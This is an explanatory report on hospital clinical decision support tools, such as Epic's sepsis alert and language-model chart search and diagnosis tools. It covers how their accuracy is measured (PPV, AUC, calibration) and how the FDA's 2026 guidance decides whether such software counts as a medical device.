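# Clinical decision support in hospitals: classification, responsibility and monitoring of predictive and language-model tools

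## The tools, the people responsible and the measures of accuracy

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians information, alerts or recommendations to inform decisions about a particular patient's care. Hospitals have had simple forms of it for decades, such as the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. Two newer kinds raise harder questions. A predictive tool uses a patient's data to produce a score or an alert for a defined event, such as sepsis. A language-model tool uses a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to read or write clinical text, for example to summarise a record, answer a question about it or suggest diagnoses. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and most surveys use a broader term, generative AI, for software that produces any new content.

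The latest national figures for the United States come from a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and October 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. Of these hospitals, 81% used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Only 32% had used generative AI a year earlier. Much of the increase came from ambient documentation, software that drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, which 73% of hospitals had. AI was used to summarise charts for nursing handovers in 33% of hospitals and for clinical decision support in 54%. The survey did not separate predictive from language-model tools for decision support, and it had no question about suggested diagnoses. The share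 of hospitals where a language model proposes diagnoses could therefore be well below 77%. The questions were yes-or-no, so a hospital using one tool on one ward could answer yes.

### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. Software that monitors every patient's data and flags possible sepsis early is therefore appealing.

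The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, whose electronic health record is the most widely used in American hospitals. Epic released a second version in 2022, after outside evaluations had found that the original performed poorly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals ran the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

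Epic built the tool from records of past hospital stays. It marked which patients had developed sepsis and fitted a model to distinguish them from the rest using gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs are already in the patient's record and include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. A hospital can retune the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

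In live use, the software recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. When a patient's score rises above the hospital's chosen threshold, an alert appears in the record and prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*) and leaves the final choice to each health system. Many hospitals also mute repeat alerts for some hours.

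Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count has come back, because they fluctuate too much. Wong and colleagues found that 30% of the patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan already met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the tool could not have warned anyone about them.

### The language model that proposes diagnoses

Scout is a language-model tool that Duke University's health system built and runs inside its Epic electronic health record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A clinician opens a patient's chart and types a request in ordinary language, such as "summarize this admission". The software searches that patient's notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging reports, in several rounds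 if needed. The model then writes an answer in which each claim links to the note or value behind it. The median wait was about 40 seconds, though one request in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

The search step is needed because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window, and hospital records are long and full of copied passages. What the model writes therefore depends on which parts of the record the search retrieves. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a working hospital's database. The model consistently picked the right search tools, but long and repetitive data risked overflowing the context window.

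Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) covers that half of the example. The researchers gave o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital at triage, the first physician's evaluation, and admission. At each point the model produced a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's state. Two attending physicians did the same, and two others scored all the lists without knowing which came from the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers did not clean up the records first. In the final version, which *Science* published in April 2026 and the medical reference service epocrates summarised, the model's list contained the correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of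 76 cases, against 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians.

That is strong evidence that the lists can be good. However, the experiment measured the model alone, so it does not show whether a doctor who sees the list treats patients better. Brodeur and colleagues also concede that emergency decisions often depend more on how urgent a case is and where the patient should go next than on the diagnosis itself.

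A hospital tool that searched the chart as Scout does would return such a list when someone asked for it, and the reader would have to assess its prose line by line. The sepsis alert, by contrast, interrupts people who did not ask for it and gives them one bit of information.

### Who controls what

Four parties make decisions about either kind of tool. The developer decides what the model learns from, what it should predict or write, and when to release a new version. The hospital (the deployer) decides whether to switch the tool on, which wards use it, what threshold to set and who sees the output. The clinician decides what to do for the patient and can ignore the tool's advice. The regulator decides what a developer must prove or disclose before and after selling the tool.

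In the United States, several agencies regulate these tools, and *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes their roles. The FDA reviews the safety and effectiveness of software that legally counts as a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology certifies health-record software and requires developers to disclose information about predictive tools. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the large public insurance programmes, influence hospitals through payment and the conditions for taking part in them. The Federal Trade Commission pursues deceptive claims.

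These roles overlap. Richwine and colleagues found that 51% of hospitals with AI had at least one self-developed tool, which they think mostly means adapting a commercial model, for instance by writing its instructions. Duke both develops and deploys Scout. Before opening it to 8,306 eligible accounts in July 2026, Duke put it through a randomised trial, a four-month security review and a review by a committee that oversees algorithm-based decision support, and required users to take a course that lasted about 11 minutes on average.

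### Measuring a score

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the tool does not flag. Both depend on whether the patient has the condition, which a clinician looking at an alert does not yet know. To judge how likely the alert is to be right, the clinician needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

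PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. Take an invented sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, running in two hospitals with 1,000 patients each:

| | Sepsis in 10% of patients | Sepsis in 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 8 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 990 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 99 |
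| PPV | 80 of 170, or 47% | 8 of 107, or 7% |

The tool is the same in both places, and the number of false alerts barely changes. What collapses is the number of correct ones, because there are so few septic patients to find. Staff in the first hospital see about one false alert for each correct one; in the second they see twelve. In general, writing *p* for the share of patients who have the condition:

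PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They ran it in silent mode, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays. At a threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62% and specificity was 87.6%. The PPV was 14.5%, as the formula predicts, which means about six false alerts for every true one.

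The table uses fixed values for sensitivity and specificity, but in practice both vary with the patients. In the same Boston data, 0.7% of patients under 34 had sepsis, compared with 7.0% of those over 69, yet PPV was higher in the younger group (22.9% against 13.7%) because specificity was 99.2% in that group and only 67.8% in the older one. Wong and colleagues found similar variation between hospitals. Catching 60% of cases at each of four health systems required a threshold score of 14 at one and 37 at another, and PPV ranged from 13% to 26%. Accuracy figures from one hospital are therefore a weak guide to accuracy at another.

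Each threshold gives its own sensitivity and specificity, so researchers often want one number that covers all thresholds. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Epic's new model had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four systems. Even at the hospital with the highest AUC, the PPV was only 20% at the 60% setting.

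The AUC also depends on whether the tool is assessed per hospital stay or per hour. The usual method takes the highest score from each stay, which gave Tuttle and colleagues an AUC of 0.86. For each hour of a stay, they then took the highest score of the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly method is probably closer to what a ward nurse experiences, though its results depend on the time windows chosen.

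Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them will have the event. Doubling every predicted risk would make a well-calibrated tool poorly calibrated but leave its AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the patients' risks. Calibration matters most where a clinician sees a percentage and acts on it.

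### Why free text needs other measures

These measures do not carry over neatly to the list of diagnoses. The proportion of lists that include the correct diagnosis resembles sensitivity. Brodeur and colleagues found that an earlier version of o1 listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 published teaching cases and ranked it first in 52%. Specificity has no obvious counterpart, because a differential diagnosis includes wrong answers on purpose. A longer list will include the correct diagnosis more often but waste more of the reader's time. There is also no threshold to adjust. Scoring the lists takes judgement, and the two physicians who scored those 143 lists initially agreed on 84% of them.

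A summary may have no single correct version, so evaluators rely on ratings. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had emergency physicians compare one-sentence summaries by a model and by a doctor for 99 patients. The physicians rated the summaries for accuracy, completeness and usefulness without knowing which was which.

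Tools with the same average rating can make very different mistakes. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians? (2026)*, a benchmark for assistants that work from patient records, distinguishes between reporting values that aren't in the record, contradicting the record, making dangerous recommendations, and failing to answer the question. An answer fails if it includes any dangerous recommendation, but minor omissions don't make it fail.

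Invented facts, or hallucinations, are the most notorious of these errors. Fluent prose makes them hard to spot, though links to sources help. Yeh and colleagues report that a manual review of 187 claims in Duke's earlier trial of Scout found nothing fabricated. This is reassuring, but if the claims were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Scout handled 80,465 requests in eleven months, so even a low rate could produce many errors.

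Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing fact has no source link to check. Some result from how the tool is set up. Scout's users choose how far back to search, and between May and July 2026 Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole history, replacing it with a two-year window. A request over the whole record had cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. A two-year search would miss an allergic reaction from 2019 that nobody had mentioned since.

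The sepsis model gives the same score each time for the same data, but a language model's answers can vary between runs. It usually chooses each piece of its answer with some randomness, so the same record and question can produce a different list a minute later. Rewording the question can also change the answer. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, advise testers to run each case several times and to fix the settings that govern randomness. Fixing the settings reduces the variation but does not necessarily remove it. If testers run a case only once, a diagnosis that appears in seven runs out of ten will count as a hit or a miss depending on which run they saw.

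## Deciding whether a tool is a medical device in the United States

Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease counts as a medical device under US law unless Congress has excluded it. The FDA can require a manufacturer to show that a device is safe and effective before selling it, but has no such power over software that isn't a device. A hospital therefore needs to know whether the tool it is buying is a device, because the FDA will not have reviewed it otherwise.

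Congress wrote an exclusion for decision support into the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes several kinds of software out of the device definition, most of them mundane, such as billing systems, wellness apps and electronic records. Paragraph (1)(E) covers decision support, and it comes with conditions. In the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* they form one long sentence. As questions, they are:

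1. Does the developer intend the software to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (a test on a sample such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system (such as a heart monitor)? The answer must be no.
2. Is its purpose to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines? The answer must be yes.
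3. Is its purpose to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease? The answer must be yes.
4. Is its purpose to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them? The answer must be yes.

Software that passes all four is Non-Device CDS. Failing one is enough to keep it a device.

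These questions apply to each function of a product separately. A health record system can contain a drug-allergy warning that is not a device and a sepsis alarm that is. Classification also depends on what the developer intends the software to do, so the same model can be a device when sold for one use but not for another.

Congress did not define most of these terms. The FDA interprets them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. This replaced a 6 January version that contained a stray reference to time-critical decisions in the discussion of recommendations. The guidance is not binding, and a developer can take another approach that satisfies the statute. But it is the best available indication of which products the FDA will pursue. A developer that is still unsure can ask the agency for a determination through a 513(g) request.

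### Images, signals and patterns

A medical image is any picture taken for a medical purpose, such as a CT scan or a pathology slide, or any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose. The FDA counts enhancing an image, measuring something in it and looking for a nodule as analysis. Software that analyses scans is therefore a device, whatever else it does.

A signal is the raw response of a laboratory test or a body sensor. When a blood sample reacts with a test chemical, an instrument detects an electrical or optical response, and the software that converts this response into a potassium level is a device function. Once the result is in the patient's record as "potassium 4.0 mmol/L", it is medical information, and other software may analyse it without failing this criterion. Similarly, software may analyse a radiologist's written report, which is medical information, but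 fails the criterion if it analyses the scan itself.

The line is harder to draw for patterns, which are series of repeated measurements. A single glucose test is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. Routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters generally do not make a pattern. Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings do, even if the software takes them from the health record, and so do repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Yet the FDA lists software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests options for intravenous fluids among functions that are not devices, if the clinician can review the basis for the suggestions. The agency calls this a continuum and gives no cut-off, so a developer whose tool reads vital signs every four hours has to guess whether those readings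 form a pattern.

### Medical information

The criterion on medical information is easier to meet. The statute allows software to "analyze" medical information but not images or signals, so the outcome depends on the kind of data the software analyses. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* pointed out that using one verb both to exclude software and to include it is confusing.

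Symptoms, diagnoses, test results, discharge summaries, textbooks, guidelines and peer-reviewed studies all qualify as medical information. The FDA also requires the relevance of the information to rest on "well-understood and accepted sources". A tool that predicts heart disease from genetic variants with no established link to the disease fails this requirement, and it also fails because it analyses a pattern.

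### Recommendation or directive

To fall outside the definition of a device, the software must advise a health care professional. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, although the FDA chooses not to regulate some of it under other policies.

The advice must also be a recommendation, which the FDA takes to exclude any "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of treatment options for an irregular heartbeat meets this requirement, even if the software ranks them. Software that flags patients at high risk of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin and indicates the antidote does not meet it.

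When only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion, the FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The software still fails the remaining criterion and is legally a device.

The FDA illustrates the policy with pairs of nearly identical tools. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a slide deck two FDA officials presented at a March 2026 town hall, explains why each rejected version fails.

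| The FDA does not intend to enforce | The FDA still regulates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same data | Too little time to review the basis |
| Gives a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values | Gives a definitive diagnosis from images, waveforms or other signals | Analyses images or signals, and directs the clinician's judgement |
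| Recommends a specific antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Does the same but also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Analyses a signal |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Picks a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Too little time to review the basis |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Too little time to review the basis |

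The two cardiovascular examples differ only in time horizon. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of the town hall, Aneesh Deoras, one of the two officials, rejected the rule that any prediction within 24 hours makes software a device. He said that some software predicting harm in that period could still meet the criterion on independent review. The deciding factor is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis of the advice. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's client note, comes close to the rule Deoras rejected by giving "within 24 hours" as an example of an immediate response.

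The two diagnosis examples differ in both the data used and the certainty of the answer. The difference in data alone would be enough to make the second tool a device. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA classes software that ranks possible diagnoses from the appearance of an abnormality in an image as a device, even though it produces a list. The permitted tool needs enforcement discretion only because it may sometimes show a single diagnosis, when the alternatives are highly improbable. A tool that always offered several diagnoses would meet the criterion on recommendations outright.

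### Independent review of the basis

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that the developer tell the clinician four things:

- what the software is for, who should use it and on which patients;
- what data it needs, and of what quality;
- in plain language, how the developer built and tested the algorithm, on which patients, and with what results;
- for the patient at hand, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as a missing test result.

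The clinician should also be able to see how the logic applied to the patient, such as which of their features matched which line of a guideline. The FDA expects all this even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary, though it asks developers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the clinician.

In two of the FDA's examples, software counts as a device only because of inadequate disclosure. One is software that reads a woman's record and latest mammography report and lists follow-up options. It works from the written report, gives options and supports decisions that are not urgent. The developer discloses that it trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten sites. But it does not make clear which information the software takes from the record or the report, whether the training and test data were kept separate, or how the cases were spread across sites, ethnic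 groups and levels of breast density. The clinician also cannot see which variables drove the recommendation.

The other tool ranks treatments for depression by analysing outcomes in a database of clinical studies. It shows the clinician which facts about the patient it used. It does not provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the drug label warnings, so it is a device. The guidance also describes a cancer tool that works in almost the same way, ranking chemotherapy drugs from a database of studies. That tool provides everything the depression tool omits, so it is Non-Device CDS. A developer can therefore change a product's legal status by changing the information it displays, without changing the model.

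Disclosure cannot keep a tool for urgent decisions from being classified as a medical device. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, however well the developer explains it. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, in which a clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert appeared.

A sepsis alarm is a device because it gives a specific diagnostic output and because it supports a time-critical decision, either of which would be enough. The FDA's example is software that checks a patient's data for an emergency such as stroke or sepsis and alerts a professional when it finds one. Enforcement discretion does not apply, because it covers only software that would be excluded from the device definition if it did not give a single output.

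An alarm is not automatically a medical device. According to Deoras in the FDA transcript, an alert that conveys a recommendation meeting all four criteria may be Non-Device CDS. Use in acute or intensive care does not determine whether a tool is a device.

### Classifying three tools

The guidance does not name commercial products, so the analysis below applies its reasoning to the Epic sepsis alert, a language model that searches the chart and proposes diagnoses, and a language model that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. Many hospitals will encounter this third type of tool. A doctor types a question, such as how to treat pneumonia in pregnancy, and the model writes an answer with citations.

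| Question | Sepsis alert | Model that proposes diagnoses | Literature question-answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, signals or patterns? | Passes with occasional vital signs; may fail with hourly ones | Passes if it reads reports and single results; fails if it reads scans or heart tracings | Passes |
| Medical information? | Passes | Passes for the patient's record; unsettled for what the model learned in training | Passes if the answer rests on studies and guidelines |
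| Recommendation to a professional? | Fails: it flags one condition | A list passes; a single diagnosis needs enforcement discretion | Passes for reference information or a list of options; a single treatment needs enforcement discretion |
| Independent review? | Fails: the decision is urgent | Depends on what it shows and where staff use it | Passes if clinicians can open the sources and the question is not urgent |
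| Likely result | Device | Either, depending on design and use | Non-Device CDS for reference use |

A sepsis alert is the clearest case of a tool that counts as a medical device. Switching off the alert and showing the score in a column that doctors look at on their rounds probably would not avoid regulation. The FDA extends enforcement discretion to software that gives a single risk score only if it meets the other criteria, and sepsis treatment is too urgent for a leisurely review. A score for the risk of readmission within 90 days would be much more likely to qualify.

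The diagnostic model is harder to classify. If it searches the same notes, results and reports as Duke's Scout, it is using medical information. But a tool with access to the whole chart will also find hourly oxygen readings, and if it reports that the patient's oxygen level has been falling since midnight, it has arguably analysed a pattern. A developer can prevent this by restricting what the search retrieves. If the developer later lets the model process the scans themselves, the diagnostic function becomes a device.

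The criterion on medical information raises a question for language models that it did not raise for earlier software. In one of the FDA's contrasting examples, a tool that drafts a radiology summary and suggests a diagnosis loses enforcement discretion if it uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. A language model learns from a vast mixture of text, so its developer cannot trace a suggested diagnosis to a particular textbook. The FDA has not said whether this counts as using unverified information. Making the model answer from a fixed set of guidelines and cite them would at least reduce the problem.

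A sepsis alert can produce only one kind of output, but the form of a language model's answer depends on the question. It gives a list when asked for a differential diagnosis, but may just answer yes when asked whether the patient has a blood clot in the lung. A single answer qualifies for enforcement discretion only when the alternatives are highly improbable, which will not always be the case. The developer can instruct the model always to give alternatives, and the hospital should test whether it does.

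Whether a doctor can independently review a tool's suggestions depends on the setting. On a general medical ward, a doctor treating a patient with weeks of unexplained fever has time to read a list of possible diagnoses and open the linked results. With good links and adequate information about testing, the tool could be Non-Device CDS. Brodeur and colleagues had o1 list diagnoses at emergency triage, where the next decision may be whether to treat within minutes. The same model would probably not qualify if it were sold for that purpose.

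The summaries that Scout already writes are a separate function and easier to classify. The FDA says that patient data reports and summaries meet the criterion on recommendations, provided that the software meets the other three. The status of tools that draft clinical notes is less clear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA has sometimes described documentation software as administrative support, in which case these criteria would not apply.

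The literature tool is the most likely of the three to escape regulation. The FDA's list of functions that can be Non-Device CDS includes matching a patient's details to peer-reviewed publications and providing reference information about a disease. However, the tool in the depression example failed partly because it did not make the full study reports available. A literature tool has the same defect if it recommends a treatment for a particular patient based on studies its users cannot open. Many medical journals are behind paywalls, and doctors may see only the abstract if their hospital's library does not subscribe. A tool that reads one study and tells the doctor to prescribe one drug when either of two would do is also directing treatment rather than providing reference information.

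### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) had interpreted the criterion on recommendations much more strictly. It excluded anything that supported a time-critical decision, and it treated any risk score for a specific condition as a specific output. It also excluded single recommendations, because a clinician who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without looking at other information. According to Covington, developers therefore seemed to need a list of options in every case, even when only one was clinically appropriate.

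The 2026 version removes the sentence about risk scores and offers enforcement discretion for single outputs, including scores. It moves the discussion of time-critical use and automation bias to the criterion on independent review. Some data that clinicians do not commonly discuss with each other or with patients can now count as medical information if accepted sources support its relevance. The new version also recommends a summary of the software's "general approach", with detail suited to the user, instead of its logic or methods. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) welcome this change in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, on the FDA Law Blog, because they thought the old disclosure recommendations were virtually impossible to meet.

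The new guidance makes a large practical difference for a cardiovascular risk calculator but none for a sepsis alarm. The alarm was a device in 2022 and still is, though the FDA's reasoning has changed.

Enforcement discretion gives a tool weaker protection than Non-Device CDS status. The FDA's position is that software with a single recommendation fails a criterion and is a device, but one for which the agency has chosen not to enforce device requirements. Cooley, by contrast, describes such software as able to be "non-device CDS". Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion. To do so, the agency can revise its guidance, and it made the January 2026 changes without asking for comments first. To bring Non-Device CDS back under regulation, the U.S. Code requires the FDA to find that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences,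 publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment before issuing a final order. A hospital that depends on a tool under enforcement discretion should ask the developer what it would do if the policy changed.

At the end of May 2026, *Step 6* of FDA's online questionnaire, which helps developers classify their software, still had the old 2022 wording on risk scores and time-critical use.

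### Whether the FDA has gone beyond the statute

The 2022 guidance met strong opposition. In *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, Akin Gump wrote that it narrowed the exemption proposed in a 2019 draft, which had also said the FDA would not regulate some lower-risk devices. Ropes & Gray objected in *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) that the FDA had dropped the draft's main idea, the distinction between software that "drives" a clinical decision and software that only "informs" it. In February 2023 the CDS Coalition, which represents software developers, health care providers and others, petitioned the agency to rescind the guidance, arguing that it exceeded Congress's definition (Healthcare IT News, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). Barbara Evans, a law professor, filed a second petition in July 2023 (McCarty,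 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). The Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024) made the same complaint, describing the exemption as covering software that supplements a provider's care and does not direct it.

The opposition was not universal. MedTech Dive reported that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic found the clarity helpful.

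Critics of the FDA's position on single recommendations have the better argument. The statute requires "recommendations", and Covington thinks the FDA relied heavily on the plural. But a tool that gives each patient's doctor one suggestion still provides recommendations in the ordinary sense of the word. The FDA kept its interpretation but stopped enforcing it, which gives developers most of what they wanted and leaves the legal question open.

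The argument over urgency is closer. The exemption does not contain the words "time-critical", and the CDS Coalition wanted the FDA to accept that an urgent decision does not automatically make the software a device. But the statute requires exempt software to enable clinicians to review the basis for its advice, and they cannot do this properly without enough time. Urgency therefore fits better under that criterion, where the FDA has now moved it. The critics still have one good textual point, which is that the U.S. Code lists whether a professional has "a reasonable opportunity" to review the basis among the factors for bringing exempt software back under regulation by order. One could conclude that Congress expected the FDA to deal with urgent uses through that procedure, case by case and with public comment.

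The FDA's evidence is also thin. Cooley notes that the agency's only citation for the effect of urgency on automation bias is an aerospace conference paper from 2004. Experiments with clinicians are a better guide to how people treat automated advice.

### Tools that nobody reviews

Other critics worry that the FDA is now too lenient. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that it used to be too conservative about low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. They also question whether the FDA put innovation ahead of safety, and criticise it for making such large changes without public comment.

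For a tool under enforcement discretion, the developer decides whether only one option is clinically appropriate, and Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how to judge this. The guidance recommends that developers describe their validation studies, but the agency does not check the descriptions before the tool is sold. The performance of an unreviewed risk score could vary between hospitals as much as that of Epic's sepsis score does, and a hospital would learn of it only by testing the score on its own patients.

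The change is limited, because software that analyses images or signals, or that supports urgent decisions, is still regulated. Mistakes with the tools newly released from oversight will mostly cause harm more slowly and be easier to catch. They will not all be minor, as the examples of enforcement discretion include tools for choosing an antibiotic and estimating the risk of death after a lung transplant.

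### Reviewing the basis of a language model's answer

The FDA's 2026 guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the approaches that a developer might summarise for clinicians, as it did in 2022, and the mammography tool in its examples is plainly a product of machine learning. Covington is therefore not quite right to call the guidance silent on AI, nor are Gonzalez and Newberger to write that it does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. But Covington is right about the larger gap, since the guidance does not explain how a chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria. The FDA discussed generative AI separately, in a 2026 discussion paper.

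According to the FDA transcript of the town hall, Deoras said that software built on a large language model "may meet" the criterion on independent review if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations. This is the closest available answer, but it does not exclude any such software and gives developers little guidance.

Whether a tool is a device depends heavily on what "basis" means. Soon after the Cures Act passed, FDA Law Blog's *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation* argued that it had to mean the clinical grounds for a recommendation rather than code and algorithms, and that links might often be enough. On that reading, a language model that cites the guideline and the patient's potassium result has shown its basis, because the doctor can open both and decide whether they support the advice.

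The FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the logic applied to the patient, and it faulted the mammography tool for hiding the variables that influenced its output. The developer of a conventional risk model can usually list the variables that raised a patient's score. A language model can generate an explanation of its reasoning, but that explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer. If the FDA applied the mammography standard strictly, few language-model tools would meet it.

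The more permissive reading seems closer to the statute, which refers to the basis for the recommendations, not to how the software works. But links only let a doctor check what the model included, and the FDA also wants recommendations to rest on inputs that do not omit material information. A doctor who sees a well-sourced list of five diagnoses cannot tell that the search missed a three-year-old biopsy report unless the tool states which part of the record it searched.

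The criterion also concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, not whether they do it, so a tool could qualify as Non-Device CDS even if hardly anyone opens the links. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing, but Deoras said the agency has no specific recommendations on what kind.

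## FDA review of regulated tools and its plans for generative AI

A sepsis alert is a medical device, so its manufacturer usually needs FDA authorization before selling it. The evidence the manufacturer must provide depends on the device's risk class and on whether a similar product is already on the market.

### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages. Their manufacturers follow the general controls that apply to every device, which include registering with the FDA, listing the product, labelling it truthfully and reporting injuries. Class II covers moderate-risk products and adds special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. Class III covers the highest-risk products, such as implanted pacemakers.

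Most Class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it "clears" the device.

A new type of device has no predicate, so it falls into Class III automatically, even if its risk is modest. The De Novo route lets the manufacturer ask for Class I or II instead by showing that general and special controls can give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. When the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later products of that type can use the first as their predicate.

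Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must show reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness with evidence about its own product, typically from clinical trials, rather than relying on a predicate. Strictly speaking, only these devices are "FDA approved", though sales material often uses the phrase more loosely.

### Two sepsis tools that went through review

The Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, was the first sepsis software the FDA authorized. The FDA (2024) granted its De Novo request on 2 April 2024 and put it in Class II. The decision took almost eleven months, although the law allows 120 days.

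A doctor who suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture can request an ImmunoScore, so the tool works more like a laboratory test than an alarm. The software combines up to 22 values from the record into a number and one of four risk categories. According to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, Prenosis validated the tool on stored data from 746 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied training data. In the main analysis of 698 patients, 3% of those in the low category had sepsis, compared with 13% in the medium, 37% in the high and 70% in the very high. The AUC was 0.81, against a goal of 0.75. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had already developed it by the time the score was ready, so the study tested recognition more than prediction.

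The FDA's order also set the special controls for every later product of this type. Manufacturers must test the software on representative patients whose data were not used in training, report results by site and demographic group, and examine what happens when inputs are missing or inaccurate. They must check that clinicians can interpret the output. After sale, they must monitor performance and tell users about it, but none of the controls requires evidence that the software improves patient outcomes.

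On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, with the ImmunoScore as its predicate. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency had received the submission almost fourteen months earlier. The device is much closer to Epic's alert than to the ImmunoScore, which is not for continuous monitoring. It monitors every adult in the emergency department or on a ward, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, using 115 items from the record, and displays the flag "Sepsis Risk High". The FDA still accepted that both tools help clinicians assess the risk of sepsis, and that their differences raised no new kinds of question about safety.

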